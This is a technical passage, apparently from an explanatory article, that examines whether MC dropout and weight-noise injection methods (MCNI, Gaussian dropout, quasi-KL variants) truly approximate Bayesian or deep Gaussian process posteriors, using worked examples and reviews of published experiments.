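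Finite rank also limits how much uncertainty can remain after observations. Suppose a function of one input has the ReLU covariance above and is observed without noise at x = 1 and x = −1. Under the full process, the standard deviation at x = 10 falls from 7.1 to 4.0. Under a finite-rank model with just two fixed features, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), the two observations determine both output weights, so no uncertainty is left at x = 10 or anywhere else. With 50 fixed features, 50 noise-free observations would normally be enough to remove all uncertainty. In a real network, uncertainty about the first layer restores some of it, but there is no reason for the result to match the full process.

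The posterior that training approximates belongs to a finite Bayesian network, so the proof could have started from that network. Gal and Ghahramani note in their appendix that their derivation can also be read as variational inference in a Bayesian neural network. Their paper *On Modern Deep Learning and Variational Inference* derives the dropout loss this way. It puts standard normal priors on the weight tables and chooses the dropout q, without using a Gaussian process. This version also covers convolutional networks, which reuse the same weights at every position in an image and need not correspond to any Gaussian process.

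After going from the noisy network to a Gaussian process, Yuan and colleagues use the wide-network theorem to get from the process back to Bayesian neural networks. This step is unnecessary, because the auxiliary weights already gave a Bayesian network exactly. The theorem is also the wrong one for regression networks with 50 or 100 hidden units, and its limit is a single Gaussian process, not a deep one. Lee and colleagues, whom Yuan's paper cites for the theorem, describe stacked Gaussian processes as a separate line of work that gives "a richer class of probabilistic models".

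### When a network does become a deep process

A network can converge to a deep Gaussian process if some of its layers stay narrow while the others grow wider. In a network with hidden layers of 5,000, 3 and 5,000 units, the part before the narrow layer computes three random functions, each close to a draw from a Gaussian process. The part after it takes the values of those three functions as input and is close to another Gaussian process. *Wide Neural Networks with Bottlenecks are Deep Gaussian Processes* proves the convergence, and the difficult part of the proof is showing that the limit of the composition is the composition of the limits. The paper also remarks that Gal and Ghahramani had not formally verified that their network converges to a deep Gaussian process.

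It also proves that a network with one bottleneck becomes a single Gaussian process again if the narrow layer widens too. The correlation between the squares of two outputs shows how quickly this happens. In a plain Gaussian process of this kind, the outputs are independent, so the correlation is zero. In a network with a bottleneck, the outputs themselves are uncorrelated, but their squares are correlated because both outputs depend on the same few hidden values and tend to be large together. For ReLU without biases or added noise, the paper's formula for this correlation at a single input reduces to 5/(2H + 15), where H is the width of the bottleneck. The correlation is 0.29 for a width of 1, 0.14 for a width of 10 and 0.02 for a width of 100. By this measure, little of the difference from a plain Gaussian process remains at commonly used widths.

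A bottleneck can still improve a model. *Wide Neural Networks with Bottlenecks* compared models on three small datasets by p(D), the probability that each model assigns to the observed data. The best bottleneck had 8 units for measurements of iris flowers, 64 for Boston house prices and 1,024 for a simulated pair of interlocking rings. All three had a higher p(D) than the infinitely wide limit.

None of this supports the 2025 claim. The regression networks of Yuan and colleagues have no narrow layers between very wide ones, and the bottleneck theorem, like the original wide-network theorem, applies only to the prior.

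### How the claim grows in repetition

Later papers that use dropout to estimate uncertainty tend to claim more than Gal and Ghahramani proved. In *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*, Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues (2025) study networks that replace part of a fluid simulation. They report that dropout is equivalent to variational inference in a deep Gaussian process "in the limit of an infinitely wide NN". Gal and Ghahramani's proof doesn't take that limit, which would remove the depth from the process. Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues also say that training creates the posterior in the form of a network, and that randomly dropping units samples from it.

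With their own settings, this is far from sampling a posterior. The dropout network has two hidden layers of 20 units and a dropout rate of 0.1%. At that rate, about 96% of forward passes drop no units, so nearly all of the supposed posterior samples are the same network. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the dropout rate is part of the family the user chooses for q.

Jeon, Guhaniyogi and colleagues (2026) follow the mathematics much more closely in *DeepSurrogate*. Their model predicts flood depths from a hurricane's characteristics, as a fast substitute for a physical simulation. They rebuild the Gal–Ghahramani construction with a finite-rank covariance at each layer and show that their training loss matches the ELBO. They write that the connection to deep Gaussian processes allows them "to accurately quantify predictive uncertainty".

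The match between the loss and the ELBO doesn't justify the word "accurately", because the match would be just as good if q were much too narrow. Jeon and colleagues also test their method on simulated data, which is the right kind of evidence for accuracy, but only for particular datasets. They also mistakenly list posterior samples of the observation-noise variance among their algorithm's outputs. Each of these values is the network's mean squared error under one random dropout mask, which is a reasonable estimate of the noise but not a draw from a posterior distribution.

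### What the covariance function reveals

The Gaussian process view is more useful for understanding the prior, because the covariance function shows what kinds of function are likely before any data is observed. Gal and Ghahramani suggest choosing the activation function and the regularisation on this basis.

Cosine units make the link especially clear. Let σ be the cosine, let b be uniform over a full turn, and give each incoming weight a prior standard deviation of 1/l. With one input, the integral is then

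k(x, x′) = ½ exp(−(x − x′)²/(2l²))

This is half the common covariance function described earlier, and l is its length-scale. A narrow prior on the weights means a long length-scale and therefore a slowly varying function. A narrow prior also means strong weight decay, so increasing the decay on the first layer, with the same data and τ, amounts to assuming a smoother function.

With other activation functions, the prior behaves quite differently far from the origin. The table gives the function's prior variance for one input, with a standard normal prior on the incoming weight. The prior on the bias is standard normal for ReLU and tanh (an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1) and uniform over one full period for the cosine.

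| Activation function | Variance at x = 0 | Variance at x = 3 | Variance at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.50 | 5.00 | 50.50 |
| Tanh | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Cosine | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Under a ReLU network's prior, the function is therefore likely to take very large values at distant inputs, while the tanh variance never exceeds 1. The ReLU prior also depends on the units of measurement. For an input of 2 kilometres, its standard deviation is 1.6, but for the same distance entered as 2,000 metres, it is about 1,400. Gal and Ghahramani accordingly warn that dropout's uncertainty is not calibrated, and that its scale can differ between datasets. They trace this to the Gaussian process, whose uncertainty depends on a covariance function that the user has to choose.

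Depth also affects the prior. For very wide ReLU networks without biases, the function values at two perpendicular inputs of equal length have a correlation of 0.32 with one hidden layer, 0.74 with five and 0.87 with ten. The correlation approaches 1 as depth grows, so in the limit the function has the same value at both inputs. According to *Wide Neural Networks with Bottlenecks*, a narrow layer can prevent this, depending on the prior variance of the weights.

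How inputs enter the network also matters. Gal and Ghahramani compare two ways of combining inputs x and y. One network feeds both into the same hidden units, which can then respond to combinations of x and y. The other gives each input its own hidden units and adds the results, which corresponds to adding two covariance functions. For the commuter's bus ride, with the hour of departure as x and the amount of rain as y, the second design assumes that a given amount of rain causes the same delay at every hour, while the first allows it to cause a longer delay at rush hour.

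It is less clear how much of this carries over from the prior to the noisy predictions of a trained network. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide, then used them to extrapolate. The spread of predictions across dropout passes grew with distance from the data in the ReLU network and stayed bounded in the tanh network, as the covariance functions would suggest. With tanh, dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2 gave almost the same spread by the end of training, which Gal and Ghahramani took as a sign that the mean and variance were converging to those of the Gaussian process.

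But they didn't compute the posterior of the matching process. They compared against a Gaussian process with a squared exponential covariance, which corresponds to neither network. The difference between ReLU and tanh also has a simpler explanation. Switching off a ReLU unit removes a contribution that can grow with x, while a tanh unit never contributes more than its outgoing weight. Additive noise has a similar effect, because a shift of z in an incoming weight moves the input to the hidden unit by zx. The spread would therefore tend to grow with distance in a ReLU network and level off in a tanh network even if q were a poor match for the posterior.

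## Does the 2025 weight-noise method satisfy its own proof?

Yuan and colleagues prove their result for noise of constant size, but the method they test, MCNI, sets the noise size from the weights. The proof doesn't cover the version of MCNI that learns its noise coefficient. It may cover the version with a fixed coefficient, depending on how the program is written.

### The noise rule

MCNI replaces each weight w in layer l with

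w̃ = w + αε,  ε ~ N(0, σ_l²)

where σ_l² is the variance of the weights in that layer. The noise size is therefore s = ασ_l. If the weights in a layer have a standard deviation of 0.1 and α is 0.05, the noise on each weight has size 0.005. Large and small weights in the same layer get equal noise if they share α, but the noise grows when the layer's weights spread out. A layer whose weights all equal 3 would get no noise at all.

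In MCNI (fixed), the programmer chooses α. In MCNI (learned), each weight has its own α, and the optimiser adjusts it along with the weight. At prediction time, both versions make T passes, each with fresh noise.

*Parametric Noise Injection* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2018) uses a rule of the same form to protect networks against adversarial attacks, which are small deliberate changes to an input that cause a wrong output. Its formula, as given in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), also multiplies a learned coefficient by noise with the standard deviation of the layer's weights. By default, all the weights in a layer share one coefficient. Any noise size that makes attacks fail is good enough for defense, but measuring uncertainty requires a particular size.

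### Noise that follows the weights

In the proof, σ₁ and σ₂ are constant noise sizes. In the noise rule, the same symbol stands for the standard deviation of a layer's weights, which changes during training. With a standard normal prior, the KL divergence for a layer of n weights with means m is

KL = ½‖m‖² + (n/2)α²σ_l² − n ln(ασ_l) − n/2

Plain weight decay supplies only the first term. The second and third also depend on m, because σ_l does.

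The logarithm has a large effect. Suppose a layer's weights have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, and α is 0.05. For a weight of 0.2, the slope of the first term is 0.2, which pulls the weight toward zero. The slope of the logarithm is −0.2/0.1² = −20, which pushes the weight away from zero a hundred times as hard. The full divergence is lowest when the layer's standard deviation is close to 1, the width of the prior. Weight decay alone, by contrast, shrinks the weights toward zero.

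If the prior's width were proportional to σ_l, the logarithm would be constant. But if the weights average zero, ‖m‖²/σ_l² always equals n, so the decay term would also be constant and the matching loss would have no weight decay.

Yuan and colleagues don't specify how their program handles σ_l, which matters for MCNI (fixed). If the program measures σ_l once before training, the noise size is constant and the proof applies. If it instead measures σ_l at every step but treats it as a constant when calculating gradients, the noise size changes during training. Once the weights settle, though, the gradient of the loss at the final noise size is zero. The trained network is therefore a stationary point of an ordinary fixed-noise ELBO, even though training didn't optimize that same ELBO throughout.

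The proof fails if the program also differentiates through σ_l. Training can then reduce the noise by moving the layer's weights closer together, and the loss has no entropy term to counteract this.

### Learning the coefficient

When α is learned, the entropy term isn't constant under any of these programs, so a valid loss has to contain −ln α. The slope of that term, −1/α, grows in magnitude without limit as α approaches zero. Yuan and colleagues note that α may become too small and suggest adding −λ‖α‖² to the loss "as needed", with λ > 0. But the slope of this penalty, −2λα, approaches zero as α does, which is when the penalty is most needed.

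One noisy output weight shows the difference. Suppose σ_l stays at 0.1 and the hidden value that the weight multiplies has a mean square of 1. The noise then adds 0.005α² to the halved squared error in the proof. With 1,000 training examples and τ = 5, the slopes are:

| α | Slope from the squared error | Slope from the entropy term | Slope from the penalty with λ = 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | −0.002 | −0.0008 |
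| 0.01 | 0.0001 | −0.02 | −0.00008 |
| 0.001 | 0.00001 | −0.2 | −0.000008 |

Training reduces α where the slope is positive. The entropy term balances the squared error at α = 0.14, or a noise size of 0.014. The suggested penalty has no such balance point, because it and the squared error add up to (0.005 − λ)α², so α shrinks to zero if λ is below 0.005 and grows without limit if λ is above it. Hidden units have different typical values, so this threshold differs between weights, and a single λ can drive some coefficients to zero and others upward. With noise in several layers, the loss is more complicated but still approximately quadratic near α = 0.

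There is also a general reason to expect the noise to shrink without an entropy term. The expected loss is an average over noise draws, so at least one draw must do as well as the average. Fixing the weights at that draw would fit the data at least as well, with no noise. *Noisy Networks for Exploration* (2017), which learns weight noise to help game-playing agents try new actions, notes that a noise-free optimum always exists. *Path Sample-Analytic Gradient Estimators for Stochastic Binary Networks* (2020) proves a similar result for networks whose units output random signs, provided training can freely adjust each unit's scale and bias.

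In practice, the noise doesn't always vanish. *Learn2Perturb* (2020), which proposes a competing defence, reports that the learned noise in Parametric Noise Injection went to zero during training, and attributes this to the way the loss is formulated. But in *Noisy Networks for Exploration*, the average noise in the last layer fell in all five Atari games examined, while in the layer before it, the noise fell in two and rose in three. *May the Noise be with you* (2023) also found that a learned noise size settled above zero without any reward for noise. Weight sharing may be one reason. According to *Path Sample-Analytic Gradient Estimators*, training pushes convolutional networks, which share weights, toward determinism, but removing all the noise may not be optimal for them.

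Noise that survives in this way may not be the right size for a posterior. Its size may depend on the initial α, when training stopped or the shape of the loss. Yuan and colleagues chose the initial α by grid search for their regression tests and stopped training early, so both choices could have affected the final spread.

Adding the missing logarithms to the loss, with the ELBO's weight of 1/(τN), fixes the problem and turns MCNI (learned) into Bayes by Backprop with s written as ασ_l. The best noise size then falls as the dataset grows, which a penalty with a fixed λ doesn't ensure.

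Another way to encourage noise is to change how the loss measures fit. Däubener et al. (2025), in *ELBO, Regularized Maximum Likelihood, and Their Common One-Sample Approximation*, find that predictions become more variable when the objective takes the logarithm of the average likelihood instead of averaging the log-likelihood, as the ELBO does. The two objectives have the same estimate when each example gets one noise draw, so the change can only help with several draws per example.

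### The missing observation noise

Yuan and colleagues include observation noise of variance 1/τ in their model, but they calculate the predictive variance from the noisy passes alone, whereas Gal and Ghahramani add 1/τ. The omission affects most of the regression results.

The first test uses 200 simulated points with x between −2 and 2. The true curve is 0.3 sin πx, and the noise around it has a standard deviation of 0.2|x|, so it ranges from zero in the middle to 0.4 at the ends. An interval of three true standard deviations on each side of the curve would be 1.2 wide on average and would contain 99.7% of observations. Yuan and colleagues trained a network with 100 hidden units and made intervals of three predicted standard deviations on each side of its mean:

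| Method | Average width | Observations inside |
|---|---|---|
| MC dropout, rate 0.2 | 0.46 | 58% |
| MCNI (fixed), α = 0.05 | 0.29 | 62.5% |
| MCNI (learned) | 0.30 | 64% |

MCNI covers more observations with narrower intervals, and Yuan's team report that this held as they varied the dropout rate and noise level. But all three methods miss more than a third of the observations, when they should miss about one in 300.

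The comparison is also weak evidence about the quality of the spread. A band of constant width 0.29 around the true curve would contain about 60% of such observations, almost as many as MCNI (fixed), without using any information about where the network is uncertain. A constant band with MC dropout's width of 0.46 would contain about 75%. MC dropout's low coverage must therefore come from a poor average curve or from a band that is wide in the wrong places. Yuan and colleagues note that MCNI's average curve was closer to the true curve, which probably explains much of its advantage.

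One could defend the narrow intervals as representing only model uncertainty. In that case, they should be judged by how often they contain the true curve, which is known here, rather than noisy observations. Adding a constant 1/τ would only partly help the intervals contain the observations, because the proof assumes constant noise and the noise in this dataset changes with x.

The second test used eight standard regression datasets from the UCI repository, with targets such as house prices and concrete strength. The networks had 50 hidden units, or 100 for the largest dataset, on protein structure. One of the two versions of MCNI had the lowest root mean squared error (RMSE) on every dataset. For protein structure, the RMSE was 0.45 with fixed noise and 0.48 with MC dropout.

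Yuan and colleagues evaluate uncertainty estimates with the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability density that a method gives to the observed value. They report the difference from MC dropout, so a negative number favours MCNI. On protein structure, the differences were −558 for fixed noise and −952 for learned noise. Both versions did worse than MC dropout on energy efficiency (by 13 and 22) and on red wine quality (by 15 and 12).

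These differences are implausibly large for a mean per data point. On the same protein dataset, Gal and Ghahramani found average log-likelihoods of −2.89 for MC dropout, −2.97 for another approximate Bayesian method called probabilistic backpropagation, and −2.99 for Graves's variational method. The largest gap was 0.1. Rescaling the target can't explain why the differences here are so much larger, because it shifts every method's log loss by the same amount.

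Missing observation noise can explain the gap of 952 in log loss between MC dropout and fixed noise. The log loss includes the squared error divided by twice the predicted variance, so a gap that large means MC dropout's errors were typically at least 44 times its predicted standard deviation. If each method added observation noise with a standard deviation equal to its own RMSE, and the spread of the passes were small by comparison, fixed noise would beat MC dropout by about 0.07. The reported differences therefore mainly show which method underestimated the variance less.

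Yuan and colleagues could have calculated τ from the weight decay, but the result might have meant little, because they chose the decay by trying values from 10⁻⁹ to 0.1 and keeping whichever gave the lowest validation loss. For the 506 homes in the Boston dataset, with a standard normal prior and the mean squared error as the loss, this range implies observation noise with a standard deviation anywhere from 0.0007 to 7. The same search chose the dropout rate from a list starting at 0.001. At that rate, 95% of passes through 50 hidden units switch off none of them, so the spread of the predictions can be almost zero. Gal and Ghahramani instead searched for the τ that gave the best validation log-likelihood, which takes the predicted variance into account.

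A better test of the spread is the risk-coverage curve, which ranks test cases by predicted variance and plots the error on the most certain 10%, 20% and so on. Adding the same 1/τ to every variance, or doubling them all, wouldn't change the ranking, so the curve doesn't show whether the variances are the right size. On Boston housing and on Kin8nm, a dataset of robot arm movements, the error rose as less certain cases were included, which is evidence that MCNI's variance contains some information about where the network makes mistakes. MCNI's error was also lower than MC dropout's at most levels of coverage, but Yuan and colleagues attribute this to MCNI's better predictions.

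### Results on images

Classification avoids the problem with 1/τ because the class probabilities already represent randomness in the labels. Yuan and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 colour images in ten classes. Their weight decay of 0.0003 with 50,000 training images corresponds to a reasonable prior standard deviation of 0.18.

They measured calibration in two ways. The expected calibration error groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. Lower is better for both. The results are averages over five repeats:

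| Method | Accuracy (%) | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 72.05 ± 0.29 | 0.0198 ± 0.003 | 0.3874 ± 0.003 |
| MC dropout | 70.79 ± 0.71 | 0.0187 ± 0.004 | 0.3885 ± 0.010 |
| MCNI (fixed) | 71.08 ± 0.79 | 0.0192 ± 0.005 | 0.3854 ± 0.010 |
| MCNI (learned) | 71.19 ± 0.80 | 0.0143 ± 0.005 | 0.3833 ± 0.011 |

Both versions of MCNI are slightly less accurate than the network without noise. MCNI (learned), which lacks the entropy term, has the lowest calibration error, 0.0044 below MC dropout. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the standard error of that difference is about 0.003, so five repeats aren't enough to rule out chance. MCNI (fixed), the version the proof might cover, is no better calibrated than MC dropout.

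Yuan and colleagues also added increasing amounts of random noise to one picture of a ship. The network without weight noise began to misclassify it as a truck when the image noise reached 0.06, MC dropout and MCNI (fixed) at 0.07, and MCNI (learned) at around 0.1. The predictions of the noisy networks became more scattered as the picture got worse, as one would hope, but one image isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

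MCNI at least doesn't take long to run. A hundred passes over the test images took 4.9 seconds with fixed noise and 4.6 seconds with MC dropout, while a single pass without noise took about one second.

### A weak baseline and no posterior

MC dropout is the only other method in these experiments that estimates uncertainty. Yuan and colleagues discuss Bayes by Backprop, Markov chain methods and deep ensembles (groups of separately trained networks) as related work, but don't test them. Beating MC dropout is a modest achievement. *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) compares it with a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network, and finds that its uncertainty varies less across inputs than theirs does. MC dropout can therefore be too confident far from the training data.

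No experiment compares MCNI's q with an exact posterior, a long Markov chain or the Gaussian process in the proof. Such a comparison was feasible for the 200 simulated points, because the network has only about 300 weights and biases, few enough for a long Markov chain, and a Gaussian process with the matching covariance needs only a 200 × 200 matrix.

Perski (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning via Predictive Coding*, added Gaussian noise to the outputs of hidden units rather than to the weights, and checked whether the spread of predictions grew away from the training data in a one-dimensional regression problem. Additive noise didn't seem to give a meaningful measure of uncertainty, while MC dropout did better. Perski's explanation is that the variance from additive noise depends only weakly on the input.

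That explanation doesn't transfer directly to MCNI. Adding noise of size s to the last hidden units gives the output a variance of s² times the sum of the squared output weights, which is the same for every input. Adding the noise to the output weights instead gives a variance of s² times the sum of the squared hidden values, which changes with the input. Weight noise can therefore produce more spread at some inputs than at others, but large hidden values don't necessarily indicate a lack of data.

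## What changes when noise multiplies the weights or switches off units?

The proof for additive noise is short because the noise has the same shape and width whatever the means are. With multiplicative noise, if each weight has its own random multiplier, the noise grows with the size of the weight, so the entropy term is no longer constant. If a whole row of weights shares one multiplier, as in dropout, q is confined to a lower-dimensional subset of the weight space, so its KL divergence from a Gaussian prior is infinite.

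### Dropout as a mixture of two narrow Gaussians

In dropout, a row of n weights equals its learned values, m, with probability p and is zero otherwise. A distribution on two points has no density, so Gal and Ghahramani blur each point with Gaussian noise of a small standard deviation, r:

q(w) = p N(m, r²) + (1 − p) N(0, r²)

The entropy of such a mixture has no exact formula. But if the two Gaussians hardly overlap, it is close to the entropy of one of them plus the entropy of the coin toss that picks between them, H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). With a standard normal prior, this gives

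KL ≈ (p/2)‖m‖² + n(r²/2 − ln r − ½) − H(p)

Only the first term depends on m. It is weight decay multiplied by p, because the row is zero the rest of the time.

To justify the small overlap, Gal and Ghahramani assume that the rows are long and that the means are random draws from a normal distribution, which puts the two centres far apart. But training sets the means, and in a network with one output, each row of output weights has a single entry. Neither assumption is needed if r is small, because the overlap is negligible whenever ‖m‖ is many times r. The formula fails only for rows very close to zero. If m is exactly zero, the two Gaussians coincide and the error is H(p), or 0.69 nats when p is one half.

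The last step sets r to machine precision, roughly the smallest relative difference a computer's number format can represent. Gal and Ghahramani use 10⁻³³ as an example. Adding noise that small to a weight of typical size changes nothing, so the blurred version behaves exactly like ordinary dropout. They acknowledge that the divergence goes to infinity as r goes to zero, but at r = 10⁻³³ the natural logarithm of r is only about −76.

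This doesn't harm training, because the logarithm doesn't depend on m, but it makes the value of the ELBO meaningless. Each weight adds 75.5 nats to the divergence, so the constant is about 41,500 nats for a network with 550 weights. With r = 10⁻⁷, which is closer to the precision of ordinary 32-bit numbers, it is about 8,600 nats. The difference between the ELBOs of dropout and additive noise would therefore mostly reflect the number format.

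### A line in a plane

Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) explain in *Variational Bayesian dropout* what goes wrong without the blur. Suppose a row has two weights, so each setting of the row is a point in a plane, and q puts all its probability on one line through the origin. A Gaussian prior gives any line zero probability.

The KL divergence is then infinite, as we can see by drawing a thin strip around the line. Under a standard normal prior, a strip that extends 0.01 to each side has probability 0.008, and one that extends 0.0001 to each side has probability 0.00008. Under q, both have probability 1. The divergence is at least the logarithm of the ratio of a strip's probability under q to its probability under the prior, which is 4.8 nats for the first strip and 9.4 for the second. This lower bound grows without limit as the strip narrows.

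A distribution like this q is singular relative to the prior, meaning it puts all its probability on a set that has probability zero under the prior. Hron and colleagues call the KL divergence undefined here, while other texts set it to infinity. Either way, the ELBO cannot be used to choose m, just as it cannot when the noise is always +0.05 or −0.05.

Both common forms of dropout have this problem. Ordinary dropout puts all the probability for a row on two points, m and the origin. The Gaussian version with one multiplier per row puts all that probability on the line through those two points.

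### The quasi-KL divergence

Gal and Ghahramani's blur is one repair. Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis offers another, which rounds both q and the prior to a shared grid of values, so that both give positive probability to the same points. Hron and colleagues prove that the two repairs lead to the same objective. The KL divergence grows without limit as the blur shrinks or the grid gets finer, but subtracting a quantity that doesn't depend on m leaves a finite limit. They call this limit the quasi-KL divergence:

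QKL(q ‖ p) = E_q[ln q(w) − ln p(w)]

The quasi-KL divergence looks like the ordinary KL formula, but for dropout q(w) is the probability of a single point while p(w) is still a density. For one row of n weights that equals m with probability p and is otherwise zero, under a standard normal prior, it is (p/2)‖m‖² − H(p) + (n/2) ln 2π. Its gradient with respect to m is again weight decay multiplied by p, so the usual dropout training already minimises the quasi-KL version of the objective. The proof doesn't need long rows or random means. A second theorem extends the blurring argument to distributions on a line or a plane, which covers the shared Gaussian multiplier.

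The ordinary ELBO can never exceed log p(D), the log marginal likelihood, so raising it is a reasonable way to choose the width of the prior. The quasi-KL version has a different upper bound, which depends only on the points where q puts its probability. Hron and colleagues warn that tuning the prior with it could favour priors that happen to suit q. They suggest this is why dropout users usually have to choose the prior by trying values and checking the validation error.

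The one-weight network whose ten observations add up to 22 shows how severe this problem can be. The exact marginal likelihood is highest when the prior has a standard deviation of 2.2, which is sensible for a weight near 2. If we fix the weight at zero and shrink the prior's standard deviation, s₀, the quasi-KL divergence is ln s₀ + 0.92, which goes to minus infinity. At s₀ = 0.01, the quasi-ELBO is already 3.7 nats above log p(D), so it is no longer a lower bound. It keeps rising as s₀ falls, even though a network with a weight of zero makes the same predictions whatever the data.

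For a fixed prior, minimising the quasi-KL divergence can give sensible results. Hron and colleagues apply it to a Gaussian target in several dimensions, with q confined to a line or plane whose direction and spread are free. The best q lies along the directions in which the target varies most. Principal component analysis, a standard method for summarising data in fewer dimensions, finds the same directions. If the target in a plane has standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, for example, the best q follows the long axis with the correct spread of 2, but omits the uncertainty of 0.5 in the other direction.

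Dropout has much less freedom than this. With a shared Gaussian multiplier of variance α, the noise can only vary the weights along the line through the origin and their mean m, with standard deviation √α‖m‖. If the posterior is widest perpendicular to that line, the noise varies the weights in the wrong direction, and training can't correct the direction without also changing the mean.

### Why Gaussian dropout needs a log-uniform prior

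Giving each weight its own Gaussian multiplier avoids singularity, because the weight's distribution, N(θ, αθ²), has a density on the whole line unless θ is zero. Here θ is the learned mean and α is the variance of the multiplier.

With a standard normal prior, the divergence for one weight is

KL = −ln|θ| − ½ ln α + (1 + α)θ²/2 − ½

As in MCNI, the logarithm pushes weights away from zero. With α = 0.25, the divergence is lowest at |θ| = 0.89. Ordinary training with Gaussian dropout only maximises the expected log-likelihood, so it lacks this push.

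Kingma and colleagues therefore looked for a prior that makes the divergence independent of θ, so that ordinary training would maximise an ELBO. Write the noisy weight as w = θε, where ε is the random multiplier. Multiplying by θ stretches the distribution of ε, so the entropy of w is the entropy of ε plus ln|θ|. To cancel that term, the average of ln p(θε) has to contain −ln|θ|. This works if p(w) = C/|w|, because then

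ln p(θε) = ln C − ln|θ| − ln|ε|

The prior C/|w| is called log-uniform because it is uniform in ln|w|. Under this prior, a weight is as likely to lie between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 1 and 10. Kingma and colleagues argue that any other prior would leave a term that depends on θ.

They also interpret the prior in terms of computer arithmetic. Floating-point numbers, which consist of a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent, roughly follow a log-uniform distribution if their bits are random. The KL divergence then measures how many significant digits q preserves for each weight. With 10% noise, q preserves about one digit, whether the weight is 2 or 0.002.

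### One observation and no posterior

The log-uniform prior is improper, meaning that no value of C makes its total probability equal to 1, because infinitely many intervals like the one from 1 to 10 all have the same probability. An improper prior can still be used when the data make the posterior proper, which sometimes happens. *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2017) shows that the posterior is generally improper here.

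Their example is a logistic regression with a single weight, where the probability of the label y = 1 at input x is 1/(1 + e^(−xw)). Suppose the only observation is y = 1 at x = 1. The posterior is then proportional to

(C/|w|) × 1/(1 + e^(−w))

To normalise it, we need its total mass. The likelihoods at w and −w add up to exactly 1, so the mass of the two points together is C/w. The mass of all weights with absolute values between a and b is therefore

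∫ (C/w) dw = C ln(b/a)

This goes to infinity as a approaches zero or b goes to infinity. No constant can turn it into a probability distribution, so there is no posterior for q to approximate.

More data wouldn't make the posterior proper. Hron and colleagues prove that it is improper whenever the likelihood is continuous and positive at zero for at least one weight. Ordinary networks meet this condition, because setting one weight to zero makes the predictions worse but doesn't make the observed data impossible. The posterior density is also unbounded at zero, so no setting of the weights is most probable.

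Cutting the prior off at very small and very large weights makes it proper, but the results then depend heavily on the cut-offs. Hron and colleagues (2018) show that, as the allowed range widens, the posterior mean in this example can approach zero, infinity or any positive number, depending on how fast each cut-off moves.

Using the limits of the number format as cut-offs doesn't solve this, because a belief about a regression weight shouldn't depend on how the computer stores numbers. Kingma and colleagues give the range as 2⁻⁸ to 2⁸ for single precision and 2⁻¹¹ to 2¹¹ for double precision. After the one observation, the posterior mean is 23 with the first range and 134 with the second. These ranges are also much too small, because they use the number of bits that store the exponent, 8 or 11, as the exponent itself. Single-precision numbers go up to almost 2¹²⁸, and with the true range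 the posterior mean is about 2 × 10³⁶.

### Penalised likelihood and a hierarchical reply

Hron and colleagues offer an explanation for why Gaussian dropout still works in practice even though the posterior doesn't exist. The training objective is finite because the infinite part of the prior enters it only as a constant. Apart from that constant, the objective is the expected log-likelihood minus a penalty that depends only on α and falls as α rises. They propose reading this as penalised maximum likelihood, a non-Bayesian method that finds the best fit subject to a penalty.

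The penalty grows like −½ ln α as α approaches zero, so it keeps learned noise from vanishing, unlike the penalty that Yuan and colleagues suggest for MCNI. It also favours weights whose noise is large relative to their mean, and deleting such weights often does no harm. But without a posterior, the resulting spread doesn't have its usual meaning as uncertainty about the weights.

In this reading, users may also multiply the penalty by any positive number. Kingma and colleagues divided the KL term by 3. On small image-recognition networks, this version had a lower error than all the other dropout methods they tested. This scaling is hard to justify if the objective is an ELBO, whose two terms have fixed weights.

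Liu, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Dropout with a Hierarchical Prior*, tried to restore the Bayesian reading with a proper prior. Each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance γ, and γ itself has a uniform prior between two limits. Training picks the best γ for each weight, which is (1 + α)θ². Substituting this into the divergence between the two Gaussians gives

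KL = ½ ln(1 + 1/α)

This doesn't depend on θ, just as Gaussian dropout requires. With α = 0.25, it is 0.80 nats per weight.

However, picking a single value of γ makes q put all its probability for γ on one point. The uniform prior gives that point probability zero, so the divergence for γ is infinite. Liu and colleagues give it as ln(b − a), where a and b are the limits of the uniform prior, but this is a quasi-KL divergence. Their proposal removes the improper prior but makes q singular with respect to the prior again.

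Averaging over γ gives the prior that the model implies for a weight. If a is close to zero and b is large, this prior is nearly flat for all weights well below √b. With a flat prior, the KL divergence again contains −ln|θ|, so the model's true ELBO favors large weights and differs from the objective of Gaussian dropout. The cancellation happens only because each weight gets a prior fitted to its own value.

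The method did improve accuracy. Liu and colleagues report an error of 38.5% on CIFAR-10 with the largest network they tried, compared with 42.6% for the method of Kingma and colleagues. This is evidence that the penalty is better, but accuracy is weak evidence of whether q resembles a posterior.

### Switches that the data never update

*Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2021) compares dropout with exact answers on two problems that have them. In the first, the target is an eight-dimensional Gaussian. The divergence from the target to a dropout distribution is infinite, as it is to a distribution concentrated at a single point.

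The second example is a regression with ten fixed bell-shaped functions, whose weights are drawn at random from a standard normal distribution. The observations have noise of standard deviation 0.25, and the exact posterior is Gaussian. Dropout can switch each of the ten weights on or off, so its q is restricted to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 points. None of these points matches the true weights, and the divergence from the exact posterior to q is infinite. The divergence is 3.2 nats for a Gaussian q with independent weights and 0.8 nats for a Gaussian q that can represent all correlations. The last figure should be zero because that family contains the exact posterior, so it shows how much error the optimisation leaves.

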